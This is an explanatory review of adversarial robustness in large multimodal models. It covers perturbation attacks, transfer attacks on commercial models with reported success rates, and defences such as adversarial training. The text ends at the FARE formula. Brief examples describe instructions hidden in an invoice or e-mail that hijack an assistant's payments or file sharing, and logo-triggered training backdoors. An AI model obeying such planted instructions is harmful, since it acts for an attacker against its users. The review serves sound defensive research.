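# Robustness, security and trust in large multimodal models

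## Adversarial examples and the parts of a multimodal model

A large multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images, audio or video. It answers in free text, but developers increasingly connect it to tools, screens and robots, so its output can also be a click, a payment or a robot arm's movement. Robustness and security researchers study how these models behave when someone deliberately alters their inputs or training data, and when inputs change by accident.

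The field grew out of work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 researchers showed that they could change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Other attacks on machine learning are older. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks through tampered training data to 2006, against software that generated detection rules for computer worms. But altered pictures became the standard object of study, and much of the vocabulary for multimodal models comes from that work.

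Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example broadly, as an input that someone has designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. The definition does not require the input to be a slightly changed version of an existing one. That limit is a separate assumption about what the attacker can do.

### Two ways to pose the problem

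Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within the valid brightness range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but for every network and image tested, an approximate solution gave a picture that looked almost the same as the original. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, 51% were still classified correctly under noise that made them hardly readable, while much fainter computed changes reduced accuracy to zero.

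Their other finding, which matters more for security, was that adversarial examples computed on one network also caused errors in networks with a different design, and even in networks trained on entirely separate images. In one pairing, digits altered to fool one network made a second, smaller network err 20.3% of the time, although stronger random noise caused it no errors. In the reverse direction, the error rate was only 6.6%. Still, the finding meant that an attacker could compute the change on an open model (the surrogate) and try the result on a closed one, which is called a transfer attack.

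Later work mostly turned the problem around. It fixes the size of the change in advance and asks for the worst damage within that size:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each red, green and blue value can change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

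The first formulation gives the distance an image must move before its label changes, and the second gives a loss or an accuracy at a given perturbation budget. Both use a norm as a rough proxy for whether a person would still give the image the same label. Critics objected early on that real attackers have little reason to respect this limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

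### Why many small changes add up

Why should a change of 8 steps in 255 matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with an argument about linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is $w^\top x$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$, the score becomes $w^\top x + w^\top \eta$. Within a budget of $\epsilon$ per value, the most harmful choice is

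$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

which raises each value where its weight is positive and lowers it where its weight is negative. Every term of the sum then pushes the same way. With $n$ values and weights of mean size $m$, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. If the mean size of the weights is 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314, each value moves the score by only about 0.0003, but together they move it by $0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47$. In a two-label classifier with the usual logistic output, a score of 5 means more than 99% confidence, so a shift of 47 overwhelms the picture's own contribution.

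Random noise of the same size per pixel has a much smaller effect, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical total shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.12. The aimed change produces a shift nearly 400 times as large without changing any pixel more. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows, provided that the weights do not shrink.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. (That is a visible change, though people still read the digits without difficulty.) For deep networks, which are not linear, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, meaning the list of slopes that gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. This is the fast gradient sign method:

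$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

A nonlinear network for digits misclassified 89.4% of the pictures altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as the generally accepted one at the time. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each region. If the explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a path in the adversarial direction meets significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random one. Goodfellow's argument therefore proves that linearity is enough for adversarial examples to exist, but not that it causes them in deep networks.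 The linear explanation is most accurate as an approximation at small budgets, where the loss is often close to linear, and becomes less accurate as the budget grows.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method takes one big step on the assumption that the slope at the original image holds across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption and takes many small steps instead:

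1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original, set it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image, for a fixed number of rounds.

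In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The name is slightly confusing, since the procedure climbs the loss. It is "descent" on the negative of the loss.

The climb may not end at the worst image within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the procedure 100,000 times from random points around individual images. They found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, though they did not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradients fail to reach.

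They then put the attack inside the training procedure:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the worst allowed change to the image in each image-label pair from the data $\mathcal{D}$. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, adversarial training means running projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then updating the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done a version of this with their one-step method, which needs less computation and cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

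Danskin's theorem justifies the alternation when the loss is smooth and the trainer finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial images fall steadily. They also found that the strength of the inner attack matters. At large budgets, networks trained against the one-step method learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces and had no robustness against projected gradient descent. Very small networks trained against that stronger attack gave every image the same label.

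Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against seven-step attacks with a budget of 8 brightness steps. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The wider of their two network designs reached 95.2% when trained only on unaltered images, so training against attacks reduced ordinary accuracy. They called the result "still far from satisfactory". The training also required seven extra gradient computations per update.

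### Threat models

A figure like 45.8% means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The goal of an untargeted attack is any wrong label, while the goal of a targeted attack is a specific label the attacker has chosen. In malware detection, for instance, an attacker gains when a malicious program is classified as harmless, but not when a harmless program is classified as malicious. The attacker's capabilities include the perturbation budget and whether the attacker can change the pixels directly or only the scene in front of a camera.

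Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are the most practical against a commercial product. White-box attacks measure the worst case, and a defence that withstands them also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

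Carlini and colleagues also insist on assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Some defences, for example, distort a model's gradients, so projected gradient descent finds no useful direction and stalls. The model then looks robust even though the harmful images still exist. An attacker who knows how the defence works can find them with a different loss function or with repeated queries. Most published defences have turned out to be weaker than their first evaluations suggested, often because nobody had tried an adaptive attack.

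Worst-case testing matters even to people who do not expect an attacker, because random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary searches for failures rather than relying on chance, so if a strong adversary finds none, random disturbances are unlikely to cause one.

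### From pixels to text

A typical large multimodal model consists of an encoder for each kind of input, a projection that fits the encoder's output to the language model, and the language model itself.

The vision encoder turns an image into embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for inputs with similar meanings. Most current encoders first cut the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and the encoder outputs a vector for each.

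Many of these encoders come from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained, one for images and one for text. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks and defences for multimodal models, describes CLIP as a dual encoder with a shared space for both kinds of input. Its contrastive training pulls the embedding of each picture in a batch towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other captions. CLIP can then classify images without a fixed list of labels by checking which of several captions lies nearest to a picture in the shared space.

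The language model expects vectors of a particular length, the kind it uses for pieces of words. A comparatively small network, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors to that form. In simple designs the converted vectors then take their place in the input sequence next to the user's words. Other designs use cross-attention, layers through which the text side draws on the image vectors. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, cover all these variants with one scheme:

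$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1,\ldots,Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Each input $X_i$ passes through its own encoder $E_i$, a fusion step combines the results, and a decoder $g$ produces the output $Y$. That output emerges one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

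$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}, X)$$

Every operation between the pixels and these probabilities has a gradient, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how each pixel value affects the probability of any chosen sentence. Attack methods developed for classifiers work almost unchanged once the loss on a label is replaced with the loss on a target text. The encoder is an attractive first target because developers often take it from a public source, and Jain and colleagues point out that the multimodal model inherits its existing weaknesses. An attacker who has that encoder but not the rest of the product has gray-box access to an otherwise closed system.

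The idea of an error does not carry over so well from classifiers to models that generate text. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but a caption such as "a dog on a sofa" has many acceptable alternatives, and an answer can be partly right and partly wrong. Evaluators must therefore define a successful attack, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet that definition, depends on the definition they choose.

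The inputs also differ in how easily an attacker can optimise them. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient in tiny steps. Text is discrete, so an attacker can only replace a word or leave it unchanged. This usually makes the image easier to optimise. Jain and colleagues give each kind of input its own budget, $\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i$, but the budgets are not comparable across inputs because a pixel change of 8/255 has no equivalent for a word.

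Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on a single input can compromise a multimodal model even when the other inputs are intact. The inputs do not automatically check one another, so a sound track or caption will not necessarily expose a doctored image. Training on clean data in several modalities does not seem to improve robustness, and adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive as the number of modality combinations grows.

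Unlike a classifier, a language model follows instructions, and after its inputs are fused it cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from a sentence in a photographed sign or a recording. An attacker may therefore need only legible words in the right place, rather than an invisible perturbation. When the model's output is an action, the attack can cause harm without a person first reading and believing a wrong answer.

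### Four goals for an attacker

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An attacker might target, for example, an assistant that reads scanned invoices for a company and can make payments.

An *integrity* attack makes the model give wrong answers. For example, a faint change to the scanned invoice leads the model to report an amount of 900 as 9,000, although everyone's instructions are harmless and no safety rule is involved. A *safety* attack, or jailbreak, gets the model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. The invoice is then only a means of delivering the attack, and the attacker is often the user. In a *control* attack, someone other than the user takes over the task. For example, the scan contains an instruction to send the payment to another account, and the assistant complies. In a *training* attack, someone adds altered examples to the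 training data long before the invoice arrives, so that a particular logo, for example, later triggers a hidden behaviour while the model works normally on all other documents.

Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies in the survey's tables, 20 concern integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 training, with one study counted in two groups. Images or video are involved in 58 of the studies, and audio in only 9. Most studies (36) assume black-box access, while 16 assume white-box access. The counts measure research effort and include only peer-reviewed papers, and Jain and colleagues warn against treating the small number of studies on audio and video as evidence of lower risk. The attack goals also overlap. An attacker may corrupt what a model perceives to get past its refusals, and a backdoor introduced in training may appear years later as an ordinary wrong answer.

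### Robustness, security and trustworthiness

*Robustness* is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change, whether through an attack or by chance. The 45.8% accuracy of Mądry's network under a 20-step attack measures its robustness to one kind of change at one budget. It does not measure the network's robustness to other changes, such as fog or a dirty lens.

*Security* is a property of a whole system facing an adversary with specified goals, knowledge and access. Suppose an assistant reads a user's e-mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The model may perceive every word correctly and still cause a breach, because it has permission to send files and nothing checks the request. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that serious breaches can occur even when each component behaves well in isolation. They also tested 15 defences. Those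 inside the model reached at most 51.8% accuracy on adversarial examples under one class of attack, whereas filters around the model looked more promising.

*Trustworthiness* covers the properties that would justify relying on a model, including truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Improving one can weaken another. Vassilev and colleagues note that a system optimised for adversarial robustness may lose accuracy and treat groups less fairly. A hospital would have good reason not to trust a model for medical scans that missed more tumours in one group of patients than in another, even if the model was robust enough to resist every altered image in a test.

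Authors use "safety" and "security" differently. Sun and colleagues, for instance, classify adversarial examples and jailbreaks as "safety" problems because they exploit failures inside the model, and reserve "security" for threats that arise between the model and the software around it. Many others call any deliberate attack a security problem. When two papers reach different conclusions about whether a model is secure, it is worth checking first whether they define "security" the same way.

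## Small image changes that make a model see something else

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made small, bounded changes to a photograph of water birds, and a model then described it as a rusty metal object partly under water. The language model worked normally but from a false representation of the picture. This is an integrity attack on perception, and most research on such attacks concerns commercial models whose weights the attacker cannot see.

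### Matching the embedding of another picture

Attackers therefore mostly work on open vision encoders as surrogates. They pick a target image that shows what the model should describe, then look for a small change that moves the source image's embedding towards the target's:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

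Here $x$ is the source image, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target image, and $f_1,\ldots,f_m$ are the surrogate encoders. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Projected gradient descent can maximise this average. The formula doesn't include a question or an answer, so a successful image should mislead the model whatever the user asks about the image's contents.

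Averaging across the surrogates discourages changes that exploit a quirk of one encoder. Suppose four surrogates all start at a similarity of 0.2. Raising all four to 0.6 gives an average of 0.6, which is higher than the 0.375 from raising one to 0.9 and leaving the rest unchanged.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a changed image to work on a closed model. The change must alter the output of the closed model's own encoder, which may use a different patch size or have been trained on different data. The altered vectors must then pass through the projector and change what the language model writes.

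A plausible reason the first condition holds is that encoders trained on large picture collections have to detect many of the same shapes and textures. A perturbation that carries traces of those features can then work on an encoder the attacker has never had access to. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that successful perturbations contained clearer shapes from the target image than failed ones, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

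As for the second condition, the language model has no independent view of the picture. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of an image, and fooled it 98% of the time. In one type of response the model flagged the middle of the image as uncertain and inspected it, yet its final answer still resembled the target. (Images optimised to defeat refusals transfer less well, since they must also steer how the language model responds.)

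These changes don't reliably transfer between models, though. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model and divided the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in either selection. For LLaVA, an open multimodal model, and a large CLIP encoder, the result was 0.112. Two random selections would score about 0.11 (4% of patches in both, 36% in at least one), so the encoder's top patches were essentially no help in predicting LLaVA's. Regions that matched the words of a caption overlapped somewhat more with LLaVA's top patches, at 0.223.

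Optimising an attack harder on the surrogate can make it less effective on other models. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied image–text retrieval, where a model has to find the caption that belongs to a picture or the reverse. A common attack there alters the caption, then the picture, then the caption again. The last stage lowered the average similarity between pictures and captions on the surrogate from −0.083 to −0.093. On a different model, the share of correct matches the attack broke fell from 35.7% to 32.4%, because the extra stage had fitted the surrogate's peculiarities.

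Their own method, SimVLA, drops that last stage. It also chooses which word to replace based on how closely the word relates to the picture, and ignores largely unrelated caption words when it alters the pixels. In the same test it broke 52.5% of matches, against 37.8% for the best earlier method.

The target can also be a sound or a text, because some encoders place images, sound and text in one shared space. In the formula, only the second vector changes, from the embedding of a target image to that of the sound or text. Jain and colleagues describe *adversarial illusions*, inputs in one modality whose embeddings lie close to an unrelated concept from another. A recording of birdsong might still sound like birdsong to a person while its embedding lies next to that of a picture of a fire engine. The false match affects any software that relies on distances in that space, such as a search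 engine that finds pictures to go with a sound.

### From AttackVLM to M-Attack

Zhao and colleagues trace this line of work to AttackVLM in 2023, which used CLIP and a related model, BLIP, as surrogates. It found that matching the source image to a target image worked better than matching it to text. That is one reason most later attacks on perception use a target image, and it may also limit how well illusions transfer across modalities.

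An attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, followed in the same year. It combined several surrogate models. To limit overfitting, it favoured changes whose effect survived small disturbances, and it varied the image's frequency content during the search.

M-Attack, from 2025, compares random crops of the altered image and the target image instead of the whole images. As a result, the perturbation has to include details of the target in many places rather than one overall impression of it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o.

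These methods now differ widely in how often they succeed. When Zhao and colleagues reran them against GPT-6 Astra, AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time, the Bard attack 11% and M-Attack 40%.

### Unstable gradients in vision transformers

In each round, M-Attack takes one random crop from the source image and one from the target. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two successive source crops had a cosine similarity close to zero, even though the crops usually share many pixels. Successive rounds therefore pushed the shared pixels in largely unrelated directions.

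They then kept the target crop fixed and varied only the source crop. The similarity still fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped under 80%. They attribute this to the fixed grid of patches in a vision transformer, the usual type of encoder. A shift of a few pixels puts different pixels into every patch, and the attention layers, which combine information from all the patches, then spread the difference across the whole image. The gradient also has very uneven values, so two similar patterns a few pixels apart barely coincide. ResNet-50, an older kind of network that slides the same small filters across the image, kept a consistent gradient when the crops overlapped widely.

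The successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several source crops before each update. Zhao and colleagues treat each crop's gradient $g_k$ as a shared direction plus a deviation peculiar to that crop, and derive a bound on the variance of the average over $K$ crops:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single crop's gradient, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the deviations. With 20 crops and uncorrelated deviations, the bound falls to 5% of $\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 14.5% and stays above 10% however many crops are used. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2, which is still low but evidently enough to help.

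Cropping the target image causes a different problem because it changes the embedding the attack aims for, whereas cropping the source image determines which pixels the attack updates. If the target shows a dog on a beach, a tight crop may contain only sand. M-Attack-V2 therefore keeps the target nearly whole and adds a few other images with similar embeddings.

The theoretical argument for that choice compares upper bounds on how far the embedding the attack aims for can shift. Suppose the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$. Heavy cropping that changes the target image by $\alpha$ on average shifts that embedding by at most $L\alpha$. Using a neighbouring picture with a milder change $\tilde\alpha$ shifts it by at most $L\tilde\alpha + d$, where $d$ is an upper bound on the average distance between the neighbour's embedding and the target's. The second bound is lower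 only if $d < L(\alpha - \tilde\alpha)$, and even then the actual shift may not be smaller.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Removing the crop averaging and the neighbouring pictures lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 on GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model. The evidence is weaker for another component, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new round. Removing it lowered the success rate by 12 points on Luna but raised it by 2 on Astra.

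### Results on current models

Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of source and target images, mostly ordinary photographs, with a budget of 16/255. A language model judged whether each answer was close enough to the target. The discussion of measurement covers the weaknesses of this method. The table gives the success rate on six commercial models, then a stricter count of answers that covered every keyword people had assigned to the target. The last column comes from a larger test of 1,000 pairs that did not include Claude.

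| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 88% |

The gain over M-Attack on the GPT-6 models looks solid. On Astra it was 20 points with 100 pairs and 25 points with 1,000. The exact rates are less certain. Zhao and colleagues report 60% for Astra and 76% for Luna in their main results, but 68% and 58% in their comparison of perturbation budgets, at the same budget of 16/255. A rate of 60% on 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from sampling alone, so small differences between models or methods in this literature mean little.

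The keyword column shows results for a stricter test. On Astra, only a third as many answers covered all the keywords as passed the looser test, so the attack often changes the subject of a description without conveying the whole target scene.

People can sometimes see changes made with a budget of 16/255. In a study where participants knew that some images had been altered, they identified 42% of the altered images at this budget and wrongly suspected only 2% of the originals. At 8/255, they identified 27% and wrongly suspected 7% of the originals. Someone glancing at a picture on a web page is less alert than these participants, who were looking for alterations. At 8/255, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time on Astra, 51% on Sol and 98% on Grok. At 4/255, these rates fell to 13%, 20% and 57%.

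These figures are best read as lower limits on vulnerability, because a better attack can only raise them. Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised the success rate to 73% on Astra and 75% on Sol. The attacks can also need little computation. A lighter version of M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, compared with roughly nine minutes for the Bard attack.

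M-Attack-V2 also worked on specialised images in a test on older models. With chest X-rays as source images, it succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 83% on Claude 3.7, where M-Attack had reached 31%. The target images were the same as before, so a success meant that the model described an unrelated scene, which a doctor would notice at once. The test does not show whether an attacker could as easily induce a specific, believable misdiagnosis.

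### Attacks guided by a model's answers

M-Attack-V2 computes an image without querying the model it attacks. Two other methods use a multimodal model's written answers as a guide, in quite different ways.

VISTA (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) addresses the mismatch between the image regions that most affect a surrogate's output and those that most affect the victim's. It hides random parts of the source image, asks a model about the rest, and measures how much the answers change. It also tests how readily the model accepts a false suggestion about the target. VISTA then gives more of the perturbation budget to regions with a large effect, but takes all gradients from open surrogates. One version queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the victim. The other sends the victim 121 queries per image.

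With a perturbation budget of 16/255, VISTA succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the model under attack. With queries, the rates were 97%, 85% and 70%. M-Attack had already reached 96% on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini but only 9% on Claude, so nearly all of VISTA's advantage over it is on Claude. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed VISTA's answer-based guidance, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

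However, VISTA conveys less of the target on the easier models. On GPT-5, 63% of answers to M-Attack's images contained at least two of three keywords, compared with 39% for VISTA with victim queries. The comparison did not include M-Attack-V2, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is stronger.

*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no surrogate model. The attack makes a random change to a patch of the image and asks the victim model to compare the new version with the old one. If the model answers that the new version looks less like the true object, the attack keeps the change and continues the search from there.

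The comparison is essential. When an open model was asked to rate its confidence on a scale of 1 to 100, it answered almost only 0, 5 or 95, so its ratings were useless for detecting small improvements. Its comparisons tracked its internal scores much better, and although they missed many useful changes, that only slows the search.

With up to 1,000 queries per image and a large perturbation budget of 32/255, the method made models deny the true object in 5% to 51% of cases. Transfer from CLIP surrogates did better on most models. Combining the two usually worked best, because a transferred image gives the search a good starting point. On Claude Opus 4, queries alone succeeded 26% of the time, transfer alone 32%, and the two together 65%.

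### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Zhang, Ding and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to attack. Their explanation makes sense, since a model that can tell two nearly identical images apart gives an attacker more useful feedback. Without surrogate models, the attack's success rate rose from 5% on the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion parameters, to 21% at 7 billion and 47% at 72 billion. The smallest version always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers gave the attacker no useful feedback. Targeted attacks, which must make the model report a particular wrong object, failed on every Qwen and Llama model but worked on stronger commercial ones.

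The rest of their data fits the claim poorly. Llama's rate rose only from 26.3% at 11 billion parameters to 28.1% at 90 billion, a difference of one image out of 57. Among the Claude models, the small Haiku 3.5 was the easiest to fool at 46%, compared with 26% for Opus 4 and 14% for Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 mini was also harder to fool than GPT-4o mini, at 35% against 51%.

Trends in the success of transfer attacks differ by developer. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 96% to 100% of the time on GPT-5, where more reasoning had no clear effect, but only 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. On Claude, its success rate rose from 67% on version 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5. The model used to judge success also changed, from GPT-4o for the older models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones. That is unlikely to explain the drop of nearly 40 points on GPT-6 Astra, since the newer judge was also used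 for Sonnet 5.5.

General capability rose in both families, but vulnerability fell in one and rose in the other, so capability is a poor predictor of resistance to transferred images. However, an attack that relies on a model's comparisons works only if the model can make them. Among models that can, the encoder, the image preprocessing and any training on altered images probably matter more than general capability, and outsiders cannot tell which of these a developer has changed.

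### Does success reveal a closed model's encoder?

Zhang, Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that images computed using CLIP fooled the two GPT models they tested 93% and 72% of the time, but the three Claude models only 32% to 49% of the time. They took this as a sign that OpenAI's encoder closely resembles open CLIP models. If they are right, an attacker could learn something about a secret component of a model just by sending the model pictures.

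Newer results make that inference hard to defend. M-Attack, using CLIP surrogates, succeeded on 9% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% with Sonnet 5.5. If high success rates meant that a model used a CLIP-like encoder, Anthropic would have switched to one between those versions, and OpenAI would have moved away from one between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Both are possible, but success rates alone cannot establish either.

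Zhao and colleagues tested surrogate encoders in pairs. Images altered using two DINOv2 encoders, which learn from images without captions and do not belong to the CLIP family, fooled GPT-4o 91% of the time, compared with 79% for a pair of CLIP encoders with patches 32 pixels wide. On Claude 3.7, the DINOv2 pair succeeded only 5% of the time and the same CLIP pair 70%, but another CLIP pair, with patches 14 pixels wide, succeeded just 6% of the time. Judged by transfer, GPT-4o resembles DINOv2 at least as much as CLIP, and the results for Claude 3.7 conflict on whether it resembles CLIP.

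Ren and colleagues' retrieval experiments on open models with known architectures show why an attack that transfers from one model to another is poor evidence that the two are built alike. SimVLA attacks computed on a CLIP transformer broke 55.6% of matches between pictures and captions in a convolutional version of CLIP. Attacks computed on ALBEF, which has a different design, broke 56.7%. Attacks computed on ALBEF also broke 52.5% of matches in the CLIP transformer, while attacks computed on the CLIP transformer broke 22.0% in ALBEF. Two models are equally similar whichever one is attacked, so similarity cannot explain this gap. Part of the explanation is that CLIP was more fragile in these tests, since replacing a single word in the caption, without changing the picture, broke 29% of its matches but only 9% of ALBEF's.

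A low success rate is just as ambiguous. VISTA raised success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 19% to 70% when it used answers to guide the attack, so the earlier failures did not mean that its surrogates had too little in common with Claude's encoder. Success rates across many surrogates with different patch sizes and training methods would be better evidence than any single rate. But they would only show which features a closed model shares with open ones, and quite different encoders could share those features.

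## Defences against altered images

Adversarial training remains the main defence against altered images. In large multimodal models, most researchers have applied it to the vision encoder, because altered pixels enter the model there and many models share the same encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, the two open models in most of the experiments below, both use the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP.

### TeCoA and its side effects

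Mao and colleagues published an early method for CLIP in 2022 under the name TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It takes the min-max formula that Mądry and colleagues used for classifiers and lets CLIP's text encoder supply the labels. For each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" into an embedding. If $f_k(z)$ is the cosine similarity between an altered image $z$ and phrase $k$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

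$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

The attack moves the image's embedding towards the wrong phrases, and training moves it back towards the right one.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that TeCoA training can distort anything the encoder doesn't need for telling ImageNet's classes apart, because the loss involves only ImageNet's phrases. TeCoA kept CLIP's accuracy at about 75% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, but accuracy on a collection of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%, and the average over 13 other collections fell from 73.1% to 54.2%.

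The other side effect is that training can stretch or shrink the embeddings without changing the loss, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. This makes no difference when CLIP classifies pictures, but LLaVA's projector receives the unnormalised vectors and was not trained on the new lengths.

### FARE: the original output as the target

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), does without labels and phrases:

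$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

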